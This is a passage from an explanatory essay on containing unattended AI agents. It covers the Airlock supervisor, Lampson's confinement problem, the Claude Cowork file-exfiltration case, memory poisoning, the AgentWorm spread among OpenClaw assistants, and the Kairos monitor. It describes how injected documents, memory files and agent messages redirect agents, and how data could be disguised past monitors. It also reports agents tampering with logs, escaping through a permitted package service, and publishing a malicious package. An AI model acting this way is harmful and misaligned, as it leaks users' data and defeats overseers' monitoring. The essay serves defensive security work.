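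Airlock also records evidence of its logs in an outside ledger, so that someone who later broke into the supervisor could not secretly change earlier entries. Protected logs would be useful in practice because agents in OpenAI's tests sometimes tried to tamper with the record of what they had done. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

These guarantees hold only if the processor and its firmware work as promised, the supervisor's software handles hostile requests without being taken over, and the user has chosen suitable rules. Airlock does not try to prevent physical attacks, attacks that only stop the system from working, or incorrect output from the agent. It reduces but does not eliminate the ways an agent could pass information to a malicious host through timing and similar side effects.

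Abdollahi and colleagues measured the slowdown on a development board that approximates the intended Arm hardware. File performance and the delay on small network messages worsened by less than 15%, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. They expect this to have a limited effect on typical agent tasks. That seems plausible for the nightly agent, which downloads a few libraries and exchanges text with a model, but an agent that moves large datasets could take much longer. Versions for AMD and Intel processors would need those companies' cooperation.

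Airlock also requires new code, including changes to the processor's firmware and to the kernels of both virtual machines. Anthropic's experience suggests that those additions deserve more suspicion than the established parts. The software that the agent can reach is deliberately small, which should make it easier to check, but attackers have not had years to test it, as they have with gVisor.

Airlock would probably have stopped only part of what happened at OpenAI. With Airlock, an agent that took over its virtual machine would not have gained control of the network rules. But OpenAI's network controls had already refused the direct connection, and the agents got out by exploiting a package service they were allowed to use. Airlock's guarantees do not cover misuse of permitted services. If its policy had allowed requests to the package service, the supervisor would have forwarded the harmful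 ones too, unless a rule was narrow enough to catch them.

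## Harm through permitted channels, and the price of closing them

A contained agent needs a channel to deliver its work, and a compromised agent can use that channel to do harm. The operator can narrow or close the channel, but then the agent can do less for her.

### The confinement problem

This difficulty is as old as the idea of containment. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a program that someone else wrote. She has to give the program her data, and she wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner.

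Lampson found several ways the data could escape. The program could write it to a file or other storage that the program's owner can read. It could vary how heavily it loads the computer, so that another program could read a message in the changing speed. Lampson called this a covert channel because it was not meant to carry information. The program could also use a legitimate channel, an output it is supposed to produce. His example was the bill for the program's services, which the owner has to see.

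If the bill can take any of 1,024 amounts, it can carry 10 bits of the customer's data, since 2^10 = 1,024. Sixteen such bills could carry a 160-bit key. Lampson proposed letting the customer calculate the bill herself from published prices, so that the program can't encode data in it. For covert channels, he suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might cap it, since blocking it completely could be expensive.

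He also wrote that forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop every leak, but dismissed this rule as "quite impractical". According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones would slow the system unreasonably.

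Legitimate channels are harder to close for AI agents. The customer can check a bill for leaked data by calculating the correct amount, but the nightly agent's maintainers have no correct fix to compare against, because they rely on the agent to write it. A fix of a few hundred lines is long enough to hide any password. The rebuilt nightly run is safe from that kind of leak mainly because its virtual machine contains no passwords.

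### The Claude Cowork case

Users give Claude Cowork access to a folder of their own files. In January 2026, two days after its release, the security company PromptArmor showed that a malicious document could make it send those files to an attacker. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the test, which used confidential property documents and needed no approval from the user.

Cowork's virtual machine blocked most internet addresses but had to allow Anthropic's API, the address through which programs use Claude. The hostile document contained instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files there. The virtual machine worked as designed, and Anthropic confirms that its proxy checked the destination and let the files through because the address was Anthropic's own.

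PromptArmor, which sells security services, demonstrated the flaw but reported no real theft. The main test used Claude Haiku, a small model, but Opus 4.5, a more resistant model, also sent out customer records in a second scenario.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the problem in Claude's chat product to Anthropic on 25 October 2025, before Cowork existed. According to *Claude Pirate*, his account on Embrace The Red, Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that this was a mistake. He had suggested that the sandbox should let Claude contact only the logged-in user's account.

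Anthropic's eventual fix is similar. A proxy inside the virtual machine now accepts an API request only if it carries the token issued to that machine for that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. The check runs inside the machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request that serves an attacker from any other customer's request. An agent with full control of the machine might be able to interfere with the proxy, so the fix protects better against a misled agent than against one that has broken the machine's protections.

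Anthropic now treats each entry on its allowlist as permission to use every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a set of safe destinations, but allowing its API so that Claude could generate text had also allowed uploads to anyone's account. An operator might similarly allow PyPI for downloading libraries, but in Anthropic's hacking tests, Mythos 5 used it to publish a malicious package.

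### Harmful work that someone accepts

The fix is the nightly agent's widest remaining channel. It can cause harm even without an attacker, because agents copy bad patterns in the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents on tasks that included adding a new application to a project that already had others. Agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the existing code was insecure. Telling them to be careful about security reduced the effect but did not remove it.

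When the researchers asked the agents to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. In 69.9% of cases, they recognised the vulnerability they had introduced. A separate security check after the fix might therefore catch many of these mistakes, even if the same model performs it.

An attacker can make the problem worse through the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of a task. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) points out that such a file could lead an agent to write vulnerable code without asking for a vulnerability, for example by presenting the removal of defensive checks as the team's normal style. The resulting code could work and pass every test, and the agent's explanation may not reveal the file's influence.

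Lampson thought that a program that does bad work at least leaves its customer with evidence, while a leak usually leaves none. The maintainers can see the whole fix, but they may not recognise its weakness, especially if it is the tenth proposal they have read that morning.

People who review code changes might hand the job to another agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were vulnerable to an attack in which a submission misled the reviewing agent into accepting a malicious change without examining its code. A reviewing agent is safer if it can only comment and a person or a separate program decides whether to merge.

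### Instructions that return in the next run

Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program keep no memory between calls. Many agents keep notes, and *MemoryDojo* (2026) models how an injection stored in those notes can return in later sessions.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could be made to store invented facts about a user, which could later affect how they used tools. Written warnings to the model helped inconsistently. *MemSecBench* (2026) describes how an agent can also lose the context of an instruction it stores, turning a temporary instruction into a permanent rule. Every combination of agent and model it tested was vulnerable to memory attacks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that defences against ordinary injection only partly cover these attacks.

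*Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that untrusted content rarely made an agent overwrite its own trusted files. But hostile instructions already in those files affected later sessions. If the hard part for an attacker is getting instructions into these files, an operator can gain a lot by making them read-only.

### Agents that trust one another

When agents exchange messages, one agent's output becomes another's untrusted content. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single hostile message could spread among OpenClaw assistants that share chat channels. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant saved the hostile instructions in its settings, carried out the attacker's command after a restart and passed the instructions on.

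All of this happened in 63% of 2,250 trials on an isolated network. The rate ranged from 40% for the most resistant of the five models to 84% for the least resistant. In all 90 follow-up trials, the instructions were still in the settings after five restarts. This looks much worse than the result in *Bad Memory*, but here the infected assistant could argue for up to eight turns and try three times. Differences in the models and agent systems may also explain some of the gap.

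Zhang and colleagues then switched on OpenClaw's own controls for four of the models. One control restricted which commands the assistant could run. The other ran all the assistant's tools in a sandbox that discarded file changes at the end of the session.

| What the attack achieved | Neither control | Restricted commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved its instructions in the settings | 79% | 75% | 0% |
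| Ran the attacker's command | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed to another assistant | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the immediate damage, but the assistants still carried the infection and spread it. An operator who checked only for harmful commands would have thought the problem was solved.

The sandbox's zeros occur because it discards settings, which therefore cannot affect the next session. They would not apply to a sandbox that keeps the agent's notes in a writable folder. A sandboxed assistant could also pass on a hostile message in the same session it receives it.

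An infection dies out only if each infected assistant infects fewer than one other on average. Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts per round, so the attack's success rate would have to fall below 20%. With neither control on, the rate across the four models is 65%, which would give 5 × 0.65 = 3.25 new infections per infected assistant. The strictest written warnings that the researchers found in public use cut the rate to 37%, which still gives 1.85. These estimates assume that all the assistants are equally exposed, and the researchers note that in real chats other messages would dilute the attack and people might notice it.

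A mixed group of agents can sustain an infection that would die out within each type alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two types. Each infected agent infects, on average, fewer than one other agent of its own type, but it can also infect agents of the other type, so 100 infected agents lead to about 109 in the next round. Isolation and limits on what persists reduce that to about 38.

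Using a different product does not guarantee protection either. An adapted version of Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, which a different organisation developed. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also showed that attacks can spread between different agent systems through persistent files. These are laboratory results. Matsuoka looked for a public case in which a dormant instruction spread widely and later triggered coordinated destruction, and had found none by August 2026.

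### Narrower channels, separate storage and review

People who put containment first can answer that an operator should limit what an agent can do through each channel, as well as which destinations it can reach. The rebuilt nightly run already does this for the model provider, since its proxy supplies the key and permits only text generation. For messages between agents, the operator can use Lampson's idea and cap how much information gets through. If an agent that reads bug reports can pass on only one of eight categories, a hostile report can send at most three bits to the next agent. But the next agent will then often know too little to fix the bug.

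Giving each run separate storage limits what an injection can reach later. The maintainers could give the nightly agent a read-only copy of its notes and have it propose additions for them to approve in the morning along with the fix. If the issue-reading job and the release job at Cline had used separate caches, the first could not have tampered with the second through a shared cache. But until the maintainers approve a new note, the agent may repeat the mistake that the note was meant to prevent.

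The main protection against a harmful fix is to review it before it takes effect. Review takes time, and the agent can easily write more code in a night than a maintainer can read properly in a day.

### Holding actions until their effects are visible

A reviewer can also lack the evidence to judge an action when the agent first proposes it. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up a code project by following a guide from the web. The guide tells it to install a script that will run whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Honest guides often do the same, so a monitor that refuses the script will block a lot of legitimate work, and one that allows it may leave a malicious script in the project.

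Kairos can postpone the decision. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and its file changes and network requests pass through a monitor outside it. The operator writes a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and who may receive that data. The monitor blocks anything the policy forbids. It releases an action if the details that determine what it does, such as a recipient's address, came from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to have the data. It holds the remaining actions for a separate language model or a person to judge.

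While a file change waits for judgement, it exists only in a copy that the agent can see. If the agent sends something to an outside service, the monitor can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply so it can continue. The monitor must decide at once whether to allow a request for information, because the agent needs the real answer.

In the example, the agent installs the script in its copy of the project and continues. When the agent saves its work, the script runs and tries to send out a private key, which the policy forbids. This gives the reviewing model clear evidence against the script, so it discards the script, and the real project is unchanged.

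Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo and two related benchmarks, each with a different OpenAI model as the agent. The last two columns show tasks completed without an attack.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks without Kairos | With Kairos | Tasks completed without Kairos | With Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, open-ended tasks | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
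| AutoDojo, adaptive attacker | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

A strict version of the system, also tested on AgentDojo, refused every action the policy did not clearly permit. It was about as secure as the full system but completed only 42.7% of tasks. The ability to postpone and judge doubtful actions therefore doubled the share of tasks completed, with no measurable loss of security. However, it also used 17.7% more tokens (the units in which models read and write text) when there was no attack.

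Agents still complete less long, open-ended work with Kairos. On AgentDyn, agents under attack completed 37.1% of tasks with it and 55.5% without it. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, but those that continued past two or more kept 62%. An agent that works all night would probably have many actions held.

The tests also used simulated tools connected through an adapter, not real file and network traffic, and each configuration ran once. The adaptive attacks that still succeeded targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The nightly agent has to follow the steps in a stranger's bug report, so it may be vulnerable to similar attacks.

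Holding actions helps most when the harm is visible during the run, as it was with the script. A hidden weakness in a fix may have no effect until someone exploits it months later. Kairos also recognises trusted and sensitive values by matching text, so an agent that disguised the data could get it past the policy's checks.

### Lost work, upkeep and visibility

Lampson warned that a program that works unconfined may not work when confined, and the strict version of Kairos gives a measure of this on one benchmark. CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, and Airlock slowed network traffic. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new ability needs configuring and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The contained nightly agent cannot reproduce a bug that appears only when the program communicates with a live outside service. Pirch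 and colleagues note that assistants designed mainly for security typically offer fewer features.

Someone also has to maintain the rules. Suppose this takes an hour a week at $100 an hour, or $5,200 a year. In the earlier invented example, limiting the nightly agent's access cut the expected loss from $182,500 to $18,250, so the maintenance would be worth its cost. For a hobby project where a compromise would cost $5,000, the same limits would save only about $1,640 a year, which is less than the maintenance would cost.

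Many operators seem to find security controls too much trouble. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 OpenClaw settings files published on GitHub, and none turned on the sandbox, though operators who publish their settings may be less careful than those who keep them private. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and switched to a weaker setting. A sandbox should require fewer approvals, but it helps only operators who turn it on.

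Stronger isolation can also make a product less reliable, which is why Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine. Claude can now help the user find the fault when the virtual machine fails to start. Add-on servers had caused separate problems inside the virtual machine, where they were harder to audit and tended to break when it updated. If the virtual machine fails to start for an unattended run, the user loses a night's work, so the program outside it should at least report the failure.

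Isolation can also hide the agent from a company's security software, as security teams found when they evaluated Cowork. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but says this is not the same as live monitoring. A boundary monitor like the one in Kairos could restore some visibility, since it records what enters and leaves.

### Tasks that suit containment

Containment works best when the operator can supply what the agent needs in advance and someone can check the result before it has any effect. It works badly when the agent's job is to act directly on other people or live systems, because the actions it must be allowed to take are the same ones that can cause harm.

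| Unattended task | Main channel left open | Fit with containment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs for a maintainer to review | The proposed change | Good, if she reads it carefully |
| Analysing a copy of a dataset | The report | Good, if its readers may see all the data |
| Answering customers' email | Messages to outsiders | Poor, unless a person sends them |
| Paying invoices | Payments | Poor, though a cap limits the loss |
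| Administering live servers | Commands that take effect at once | Poor |

An operator can restrict the agent's payments to known suppliers and set a daily limit. A new supplier would then have to wait for a person's approval. The most the operator can lose to a fraud is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. With a limit of $1,000, a fraud caught after two days costs at most $2,000. If it went unnoticed for three months, as the earliest of Anthropic's July findings did, it could cost about $90,000.

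The harm from email is harder to cap, because a single message can reveal the most damaging secret the agent knows and can't be unsent. The agent could save its replies as drafts for a person to send in the morning, which makes the task much like the nightly agent's but leaves customers waiting. If the replies have to go out at night, the operator could start a separate run for each customer that can read only that customer's records and write only to that customer. A hostile message could still produce a rude or false reply, but it could not extract anyone else's data.
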